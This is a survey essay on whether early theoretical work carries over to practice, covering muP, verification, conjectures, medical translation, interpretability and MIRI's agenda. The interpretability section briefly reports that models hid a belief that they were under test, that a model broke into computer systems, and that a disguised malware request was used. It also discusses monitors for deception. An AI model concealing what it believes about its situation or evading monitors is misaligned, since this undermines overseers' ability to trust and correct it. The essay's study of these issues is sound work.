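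Work in 2026 mostly agrees. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies in which transfer worked mainly early in training unless the researchers adjusted weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports good transfer even though the theory's assumptions fail. It highlights the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers and, under standard scaling, can learn too slowly and hold back the rest of the network. μP gives this layer a much higher learning rate.

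Depth is a weak point for μP. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes a test in which the learning rate was tuned on a 12-layer network with small images, then reused on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The rate worked for wider networks of the same depth but not for a much deeper one, which learned even its training images less well. Changing the data as well as the network's size made this a harder test than μP was designed for, but the rate worked for the wider networks despite the same change in data.

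Theorists have meanwhile returned to deep linear networks, the oldest simplified case. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves, for these networks only, that the best learning rate settles to a constant as width grows.

The work on μP counts as "carried over", dated 2022, for the specific problem of choosing a large network's learning rate from a narrower one. The infinite-width calculation gave engineers a rule they could use that same year. If Kosson and colleagues are right, a different rule about warmup and weight decay would have worked nearly as well, so one could argue for "reached by another route". But they found that rule by asking why μP worked. The wider goal, a theory of what features a network will learn, has not been reached.

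### Learning mechanics and the transfer gap

Simon and colleagues believe results like these are growing into a science they call learning mechanics. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's loss or the typical size of its features, without tracking every weight, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking every molecule. They hope it will also give researchers who look for circuits inside networks, often small ones, a firmer basis for their assumptions.

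Simon and colleagues compare the solvable networks to the hydrogen atom and the Ising model. Both comparisons are less reassuring than they seem, because neither Bohr's solution for hydrogen nor Ising's for his model carried over to the realistic case. Schrödinger's solution for hydrogen did carry over, but his equation already contained what made helium hard. By contrast, deep linear networks have depth but compute only linear functions of the data, and the NTK limit allows nonlinear functions but has no feature learning. A solvable model with both nonlinearity and feature learning is at the top of Simon and colleagues' list of open problems, which they expect theorists to solve within a decade.

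Their strongest example is a simple case that needed only a correction. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature $h$ and the current weight is $x$ away from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta h)x$, so the steps keep growing if $h>2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature of real networks during training on the full dataset and found that it rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there.

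The parabola gives the right threshold for the curvature but wrongly predicts that training will break down once the curvature passes it. Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training survives by including the next term of the series, as Clairaut did for the Moon. As the weights swing back and forth across the valley, this term pushes them towards flatter regions until the curvature falls below the threshold again. Later work used this idea to predict the path of training in realistic networks quite closely. But nobody has a good explanation of why the curvature rises to begin with, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

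Diaz-Rodriguez is less optimistic about work on idealized networks, citing the solution by Saxe and colleagues as an example. Theorems about such networks rarely predict anything researchers could observe in a real one, so experiments can't refute them. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this the "transfer gap" and wants theorists to state what each idea predicts for modern networks, then test it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes a position in between, treating the field as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions.

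The complaint fits much of the field, but the NTK is an exception. It made predictions that Wenger and colleagues could test, and when those predictions failed, the results showed what the theory lacked. The threshold of $2/\eta$ and the transfer of learning rates also met the standard that Diaz-Rodriguez sets. But these successes all concern how training proceeds, and none lets researchers predict what a particular network will learn to do. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics on its own will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

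In April 2026 they also doubted that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory. That doubt may already be out of date, because AI systems have since proved the results on fluids and circuits described earlier. But those problems had exact statements to prove, and deep learning theorists have not yet agreed on a definition of a feature.

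## Counts of how often early results reach use

The histories above are selected cases, so they can't show how often staged plans succeed. Medical researchers have counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and others have made rougher counts for mathematical conjectures. In program verification, the best list covers only systems that came into use.

### Verified systems in use

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys deployed software whose developers had proved that it met at least some of its requirements. Many industrial projects never publish, so the team circulated a questionnaire as well as searching the literature. Respondents described 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. The team had 65 candidates by October 2021, and the January 2026 version of the paper covers 32 systems.

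| Domain | Systems | Example | Lines of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 8 | seL4 | Over 10,000 | 31.2 |
| Compilers | 6 | CompCert | 135,000 | 6 |
| Libraries | 5 | Amazon s2n, for secure connections | 700 | Over 3 |
| Aeronautics | 4 | iFACTS, for British air traffic control | 250,000 | Over 50 |
| Web and network applications | 4 | CoCon, for managing conferences | 15,200 | 0.25 |
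| Transport | 2 | Driverless shuttle at a Paris airport | 158,000 | Not given |
| Nuclear power | 1 | Sizewell B power station | 150,000 | 250 |
| Databases | 1 | Ynot | 3,030 | 8 |
| Verification tools | 1 | FloVer | 3,000 | 2 |

Of the 24 systems with recorded effort, 13 took two person-years or less, but these figures are rough. The largest system, a web browser called Quark, has 976,000 lines, but about 969,000 belong to an existing browser engine that nobody verified. The verified kernel has 859 lines. The team estimated the effort for the Eurofighter's flight control software by dividing 35,000 lines by a typical daily rate. This gave 538 days, which they counted as 1.5 years.

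The survey can't give a success rate, because that is a fraction:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{verified systems that came into use}}{\text{all attempts to verify a system for use}}$$

Huang and colleagues collected only systems that had reached use, so their survey can't show how often attempts succeed. The same 32 systems would mean a rate of 50% if developers had made 64 attempts, or 5% if they had made 640. Dividing 32 by the 65 candidates doesn't give the rate either, because the candidates came from a search for verified systems in use, which had little chance of finding abandoned attempts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that published papers usually report successes.

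The number of deployed systems is also uncertain, because they counted a system as deployed if anyone could get it from the web. CoSMed, a social media platform, counted even though it had no users, while CoCon had been used to manage two conferences. They also report that developers abandoned a large percentage of the initially selected projects at completion or soon after, and that only a few went into constant public use. They list Microsoft's Hyper-V among the striking successes, but according to the seL4 team's review, the researchers gave up on verifying it.

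*Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) starts instead from 328 studies spanning 30 years. This is a better basis for a rate, but someone would still have to find out which of the methods railways later used.

### How long conjectures stay open

Conjectures are easier to count because each has an exact statement and a date when someone posed it. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a count by AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020.

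Many of the conjectures were still open, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data. If $n_i$ conjectures are still open and under observation just before age $t_i$, and mathematicians resolve $d_i$ of them at that age, the estimated share still open after time $t$ is

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose mathematicians resolve one of ten conjectures 20 years after it was posed. Four others are still open but were posed only 30 years ago, so they provide no information about later ages. Mathematicians resolve one of the remaining five after 50 years. The estimated share still open after 50 years is $0.9\times0.8$, or 72%. Dividing the eight open conjectures by ten would have given 80%.

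The data on conjectures fit a constant rate of resolution with a half-life of 117 years, so about 0.6% of open conjectures are resolved each year and 11% within 20 years. Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, which would make the rate look too high, but very hard problems may also be more famous, which would make it look too low.

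Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, couldn't rule out that open conjectures are resolved at a constant rate of 1% a year, which would resolve 18% within 20 years. But they thought the data were too sparse, and mathematics too changeable, to support a meaningful conclusion. The number of mathematicians has probably grown with the population, so twenty years in the eighteenth century represent far less work than twenty years in the twentieth.

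AI has now changed how much work gets done in a year much more abruptly. At the 117-year half-life, we would expect mathematicians to have solved about one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000 and the start of September 2026, and they had solved one. The same rate gives a chance of about 0.9% that at least one of the other six would be solved in the following three months. The first proof about Navier–Stokes appeared within days of the start of that period.

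In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further advances, which according to Quanta Magazine included solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

Adding these results to the old list would not give a good estimate of the current rate. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was settled after 27 years and the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP after 47. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that another of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among $n$ points in a plane. These conjectures were settled at about the same time but at very different ages, and the Kaplan–Meier curve uses only the ages. It would therefore somewhat overestimate how fast conjectures were settled in the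 past, and still underestimate how fast they are being settled now.

A rate based on 2026 alone could be too high, because AI may have first solved the problems that suited it best, or too low, because AI may keep getting faster. The old half-life is probably much too long for problems with exact statements. It was never a good guide to work where researchers still have to find the right statement, such as defining a feature in deep learning.

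### Promises in basic medical research

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) is the medical study closest to a count of staged plans. It identifies 101 articles, published in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and follows each promise until October 2002.

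By then, 27 of the 101 had reached a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. Nineteen had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were in licensed use, and only one of these was widely used. The licensing rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2% to 11%.

Some of the remaining promises may have succeeded since 2002, but probably not many, because a human study seldom followed if none had been published within 10 to 12 years. Company involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing. When an article had an author who worked in industry, testing came about eight times faster (interval three to nineteen). Companies may push their own projects forward, or they may join the most promising ones, and the study can't separate these explanations.

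Many scientists would blame such results on weak links between laboratories and clinics. Ioannidis suggested in *Materializing research promises* that the basic science may also have been at fault. Laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s typically studied one or a few biological pathways, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If he was right, the researchers had left out much of what made the diseases hard to treat, as SHRDLU's blocks world left out most of what people know.

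Lindl and colleagues started even earlier in the research process, with 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals, and found very little clinical use within ten years. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such counts, calls ten years rather short for developing a treatment. A similar count of theoretical programmes could start from grant applications but would need to run for longer.

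### From animals to approval

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) started at a later stage, with treatments already tried in animals. It covered 367 therapies for 54 diseases, drawn from 122 systematic reviews. For 281 of these therapies, at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. Half of the 281 had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomized trial, and 5% had reached regulatory approval.

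Approval rates differed widely between diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, and only 1% of those gained approval. For the other 115, the rate works out to about 10%. The rate for cancer was 20%, but there were only 15 cancer therapies.

The approved therapies took a median of ten years from the first animal study. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited human study. Both figures cover only successes, and the second is measured from a much earlier stage of research.

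Ineichen and colleagues name their sampling method as the most important limitation. They found therapies through reviews about translation to humans, which researchers may be more likely to write where some therapies have already succeeded. The order of events also makes the data harder to use for judging staged plans. For 49 therapies (about 31% of those with a human study), the first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical trial, so the animal work can't have been the first stage.

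A therapy's failure to gain approval doesn't always mean the science failed. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, points out that a therapy can also run out of money, prove hard to manufacture or go through a badly designed trial. The choice of therapies to test in people may also be poor. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had worked about as well in animals as those that didn't.

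The measured success rate can vary widely with the definition of success, even within one dataset. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 small-animal studies of treatments for acute injuries. They found that 20% of the studies had led to human trials, and they could classify the outcomes of 83 drugs. Three of these drugs (3.6%) were the first of their kind to win approval for the injury studied in animals. Including approvals with caveats, such as those for drugs that followed an established type, raises the rate to 8.4%. Also including drugs approved in only some countries raises it to 14.5%, and adding drugs approved for a different condition raises it to 49.4%.

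The 3.6% success rate that Entwistle and colleagues give for new therapies tested in animals is based on 83 drugs, all from the studies that had led to human trials. The rate counted from the first animal experiment must therefore be lower.

### Choosing a reference class for theory

To use any of these counts as a forecast, we have to decide which attempts most resemble a theoretical programme. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues have the best design for this. They started with promises scientists had made in print and checked whether they came true, which is also how we score the cases here. The scientists they studied also started far from practical use, as most theorists do.

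Drug development differs from theory mainly in its endpoint. A drug goes through a fixed series of tests, and a regulator who didn't invent it decides whether it passes. Theorists have no regulator and can gradually adopt a goal that their methods can reach, as happened when work on the neural tangent kernel produced its best results about kernel regression. The medical equivalent is a drug approved for a different condition, as were 29 of Entwistle and colleagues' 83 drugs. Approval records make such cases easy to see in medicine, but theory has no equivalent records.

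Other differences favour theory. A theorem doesn't require a factory or patients, and a correct proof can't later turn out to be false, as a promising laboratory result can. A theory of neural networks can also be tested in days on a rented computer. These advantages are a reason to expect a rate somewhat higher than 5%, but nobody has measured the difference.

Conjectures are closer in subject, and Bergal suggests using them as a guide to open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are similar. A conjecture counts as resolved whether it is proved or disproved, and by any method. The rate at which conjectures are resolved is therefore evidence about whether anyone will solve the realistic case, but it can't show whether work on a base case will help, since many of the listed conjectures may never have had a base case.

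Animal studies are the best comparison when researchers already have a working method and want to move it to a larger system, as when they tune a small language model and reuse its learning rate in a large one. The comparison is much weaker for a theory that has not yet led to a method.

| Early result | What counts as success | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in basic medical research | Wide clinical use | About 20 years | 1% |
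| Promise in basic medical research | Licensed use | About 20 years | 5% |
| Promise in basic medical research | A favourable randomized trial | About 20 years | 19% |
| Therapy tested in animals | Approval | At least 10 years | 5% |
| Therapy tested in animals | Any human study | At least 10 years | 50% |
| Injury drug already in human trials | First-of-its-kind approval for that injury | At least 15 years | 3.6% |
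| Injury drug already in human trials | Approval for any condition, in any country | At least 15 years | 49% |
| Remembered conjecture, before 2026 | Proof or disproof | 20 years | 11–18% |

A funder supporting twenty programmes would expect ten successes at the highest of these rates, one at 5%, and most likely none at 1%. The choice of row therefore matters much more than the sampling error in any one study. For a theory meant to lead to a particular practical use, the 5% rate for licensed use is the most defensible starting point, because it comes from checking specific promises against a specific outcome. If an encouraging first test would count as success, 19% is closer.

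The medical pattern in timing applies less well here. A funder who dropped any promising work that had not been tested in practice within 12 years would have lost few of the 101 medical findings. The same funder would have dropped Hoare's programme in 1981, when nobody had verified a working system, 28 years before seL4 and CompCert.

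## Interpretability: from toy models to frontier models

Those counts all come from other fields, but researchers in one alignment programme, mechanistic interpretability, have already attempted the generalization step. They try to explain a network's computation from its parts, and hope such explanations will show whether a model is deceiving people or pursuing aims that nobody gave it. They began with networks small enough to analyse by hand, and within about two years were applying their methods to commercial language models.

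In interpretability, the realistic case is fully understanding a model's mechanisms by splitting the model into interpretable components and describing how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as the long-term aim of Anthropic's team.

### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious components to study. In image classifiers, researchers found some neurons that responded to one thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Other neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. The most famous of these responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

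*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that a network may be able to represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text. Overlap may be possible because most features are absent from most inputs.

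Their toy network squeezes $n$ features into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

In the smallest version, two features share a single number, $h=x_1-x_2$. The network recovers the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works perfectly if only one feature is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network recovers neither.

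The alternative is to store one feature properly and always guess the average for the other. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{sharing: }\frac{p^2}{3},\qquad\text{dropping one: }\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing produces less error than dropping a feature when $p$, the probability that each feature is present, is below $4/7$. At $p=0.1$, the error is about 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature. When both features are always present, sharing produces four times as much error as dropping one. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between arrangements like these as features become rarer, which they compare to a phase transition.

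"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A large network can fit many more features per dimension, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

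Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They made up the features themselves, so they knew what to look for, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Their main model only stores features, while the layers of a real network compute new ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a proof that, for certain families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

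### Addition on a clock

The other base case is a network trained to do a complete task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to do addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 plus 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorized those pairs, but started getting the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

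They found that the network turns each number into angles, like the hand of a clock with 113 hours, and adds numbers by adding angles. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),\qquad k=14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others, because the cosine at $k=14$ is still 0.998 for an answer that is wrong by 8. But if the five cosines have equal weight, they add up to only 1.4 for that answer and to 5 for the correct one.

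This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. When they removed nearly everything except the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. They could also see the algorithm forming for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs improved, although they couldn't predict when the improvement would come. Anyone monitoring a model for a dangerous new ability would want this kind of warning.

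Even this base case had not been fully explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had shown what the layer of neurons computes, but not how. ARC sets an even stricter standard for explanations, which it tests on a set of tiny networks called AlgZoo.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied only to this task. They expected researchers would have to automate the work to study larger models.

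### Sparse autoencoders

The superposition model suggested a way to automate part of it. If a layer stores many rare features in overlapping directions, a second network might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations $h$, which are the numbers it produces for a given word, and rewrites them as a much longer list $f$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2f+b_2$$

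Training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the list reproduce the original activations. The second keeps almost every entry at zero for any particular word. Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry and try to name the feature.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. When they replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept about 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

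In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when they amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one middle layer. Many features were still missing. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

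A month later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much such gaps matter. They passed GPT-4's activations at one layer through an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, listed five remaining hurdles. They included missing features and the difficulty of understanding attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words.

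### A test against a simpler method

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which now included Nanda, reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with linear probes, which multiply a model's activations by one list of weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from the training examples. Classifiers built from about twenty autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

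Kenny Peng and colleagues replied a few months later that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. This defence is reasonable, because a probe needs labelled examples and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has none. But it only supports using autoencoders for exploration, and finding some of a model's concepts is much easier than explaining how the model works.

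### Circuit tracing

Also in March 2025, Anthropic published a method for studying how features combine. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's layers of neurons with a trained substitute made of features that are rarely active. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features activated which others, leading to the model's next word.

A typical prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the real model has this intermediate step.

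Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues explain many of the failures. For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For Haiku, a replacement with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

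The method also takes the attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the researchers altered a feature, the replacement predicted the effect on the next layer reasonably well, but its predictions were much less accurate many layers later.

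Nanda's toy network and Haiku can both add, so we can compare the base case and the realistic case directly. To add 36 and 59, Haiku combines features that estimate the size of the answer with features that encode that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how other language models represent numbers and found periodic patterns consistent with a clock algorithm. So language models seem to use part of the toy network's method, along with rules of thumb that the toy network lacked.

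| Year | Network | What was measured | Share explained | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One layer, modular addition | Variance in the scores for possible answers | 95% | How the neurons do the calculation |
| 2023 | One-layer language model | The layer's contribution to prediction | 79% | How features interact |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance in activations at one layer | At least 65% | All other layers |
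| 2025 | 18-layer language model | Test prompts with the same next word | 50% | Attention patterns |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts with a satisfying explanation | About 25% | Attention patterns, and most mechanisms even in the successes |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The earlier ones are also easier to achieve, because a method can reproduce most of a layer's activations without anyone understanding what the layer does.

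### Doubts about the toy model

All this work assumed that individual neurons were too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that they mostly are not. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on the early circuits that persuaded many researchers of superposition, but has come to think those circuits were misread.

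The mixed neurons came largely from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, whereas the superposition account would lead us to expect more mixtures of unrelated concepts.

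Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many neurons that look mixed started with one job and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The estimate depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

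Two groups have since published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons really are mixed.

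*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

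Clean neurons don't necessarily make large models easier to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single word therefore has more parts in a larger model, even if each part is clear.

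The new results cast doubt on whether neurons in real networks work the way the toy model suggests, but they don't contradict its mathematics. Superposition can also occur in the activations that pass between layers, even if the neurons are clean. Qwen3-32B, for example, represents a vocabulary of about 150,000 words and word fragments in only 5,120 dimensions, so they can't all have perpendicular directions.

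### From explanation to monitoring

While researchers were still arguing about the right components, the two best-known teams changed their goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Without needing a complete account of the model, researchers there had found internal signals that it had classified its situation as a test, suppressed those signals, and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

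Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that its priorities had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less by reading it. Another is that models have broken into real computer systems, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

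Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it. One language model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and another, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training reduces the error

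$$\|h-R(V(h))\|^2$$

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards a description if the activation can be recovered from it, whether or not the description is true, so a readable description can be wrong. The researchers checked their audit findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

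*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) put neurons to a similar practical test. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with the autoencoders in 2025, the components that people can interpret were usually not the best detectors.

### The case for continuing

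The strongest reason to keep working on full explanation is that a monitor, like a test of a program, can't show that a problem is absent. If an explanation leaves out a fifth of a model's activity, that fifth could contain a mechanism for deceiving people. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt containing a disguised request for malware, their explanation left out almost all of the model's activity on the disguised words.

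The work is also coming to require less human labour. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues had to analyse one small network by hand, but AI agents can now run experiments on neurons and describe them. If Cammarata is right, these agents can also study a model's neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate its features.

Knowing what each neuron does does not explain how neurons work together, just as small proofs about seL4's parts did not add up to a proof of the kernel. The new reason to think the parts are understandable therefore justifies, at best, a few groups continuing to pursue full explanation. There is much less reason to make near-term safety depend on their success.

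### Two scores

Measured against the goal of full explanation, the programme scores as "changed the question" as of December 2026. Its methods went from a one-layer network to commercial models in less than a year, so "stalled" would be too harsh, but the Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams now mainly ask what a model is thinking at a particular moment, or why it misbehaved. Goodfire is still pursuing the original question, so the score could change. If Goodfire's account of neurons holds up in more models, the toy model of superposition would also get the "reversed answer" note for its prediction about neurons.

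If the goal was to give developers useful tools for monitoring models, the programme gets a better score, "reached by another route", also as of December 2026. Researchers were using linear probes years before the toy model of superposition, and the translators learn to describe whole activations without first separating them into features, so both would probably exist without either base case. The earlier work deserves some credit, because many of the same people built the new tools and used the older methods to check them. This score covers tools that assist other safeguards. Nobody has yet built a monitor that developers could safely rely on alone.

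## Alignment agendas that begin with theory: MIRI and ARC

MIRI and ARC started further from the realistic case than interpretability researchers, who start with trained networks. MIRI started with idealized agents that have unlimited computing power, and ARC with networks that nobody has trained yet. Both wanted methods that would still work on AI systems more capable than the people supervising them.

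### MIRI's plan

In December 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical research agenda, which became known as agent foundations. Nobody knew how developers would build AI systems smarter than humans, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that would come up in almost any design. For example, an agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent itself. It may have to decide whether to trust a smarter successor. Its designers also need it to accept correction, even when resisting would help it reach its goals.

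Soares and Fallenstein proposed to solve such problems first for agents with unlimited computing power. They reasoned that if researchers can't say how to solve a problem even on an infinitely fast computer, they don't yet understand it, and faster hardware won't help. MIRI used chess as an example. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. No computer is fast enough to do this, but programmers now knew what they were trying to approximate, and 47 years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

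They had another reason for wanting a theory early. Engineers usually find faults by trial and error, but people might be unable to correct a fault in a smarter-than-human system once it was running.

Chess suits this argument unusually well because a lack of computing power is the only obstacle. In other problems, the assumption of unlimited computing power can remove part of the difficulty. Every real agent constantly has to guess facts of arithmetic, which an agent that can calculate anything never has to do. MIRI's researchers knew this and gave a separate part of the agenda to logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out.

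### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with logical uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms. So the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7 has probability 0 or 1, although a sensible person who can't calculate the digit would say 1/10.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published a solution called logical induction. They imagined a market in mathematical sentences. Each day an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing list of sentences, and these prices are its probabilities. A share pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be a theorem and 0 if its negation does. Another program slowly works through proofs and publishes the theorems it finds. The traders are all the programs that run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible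 winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

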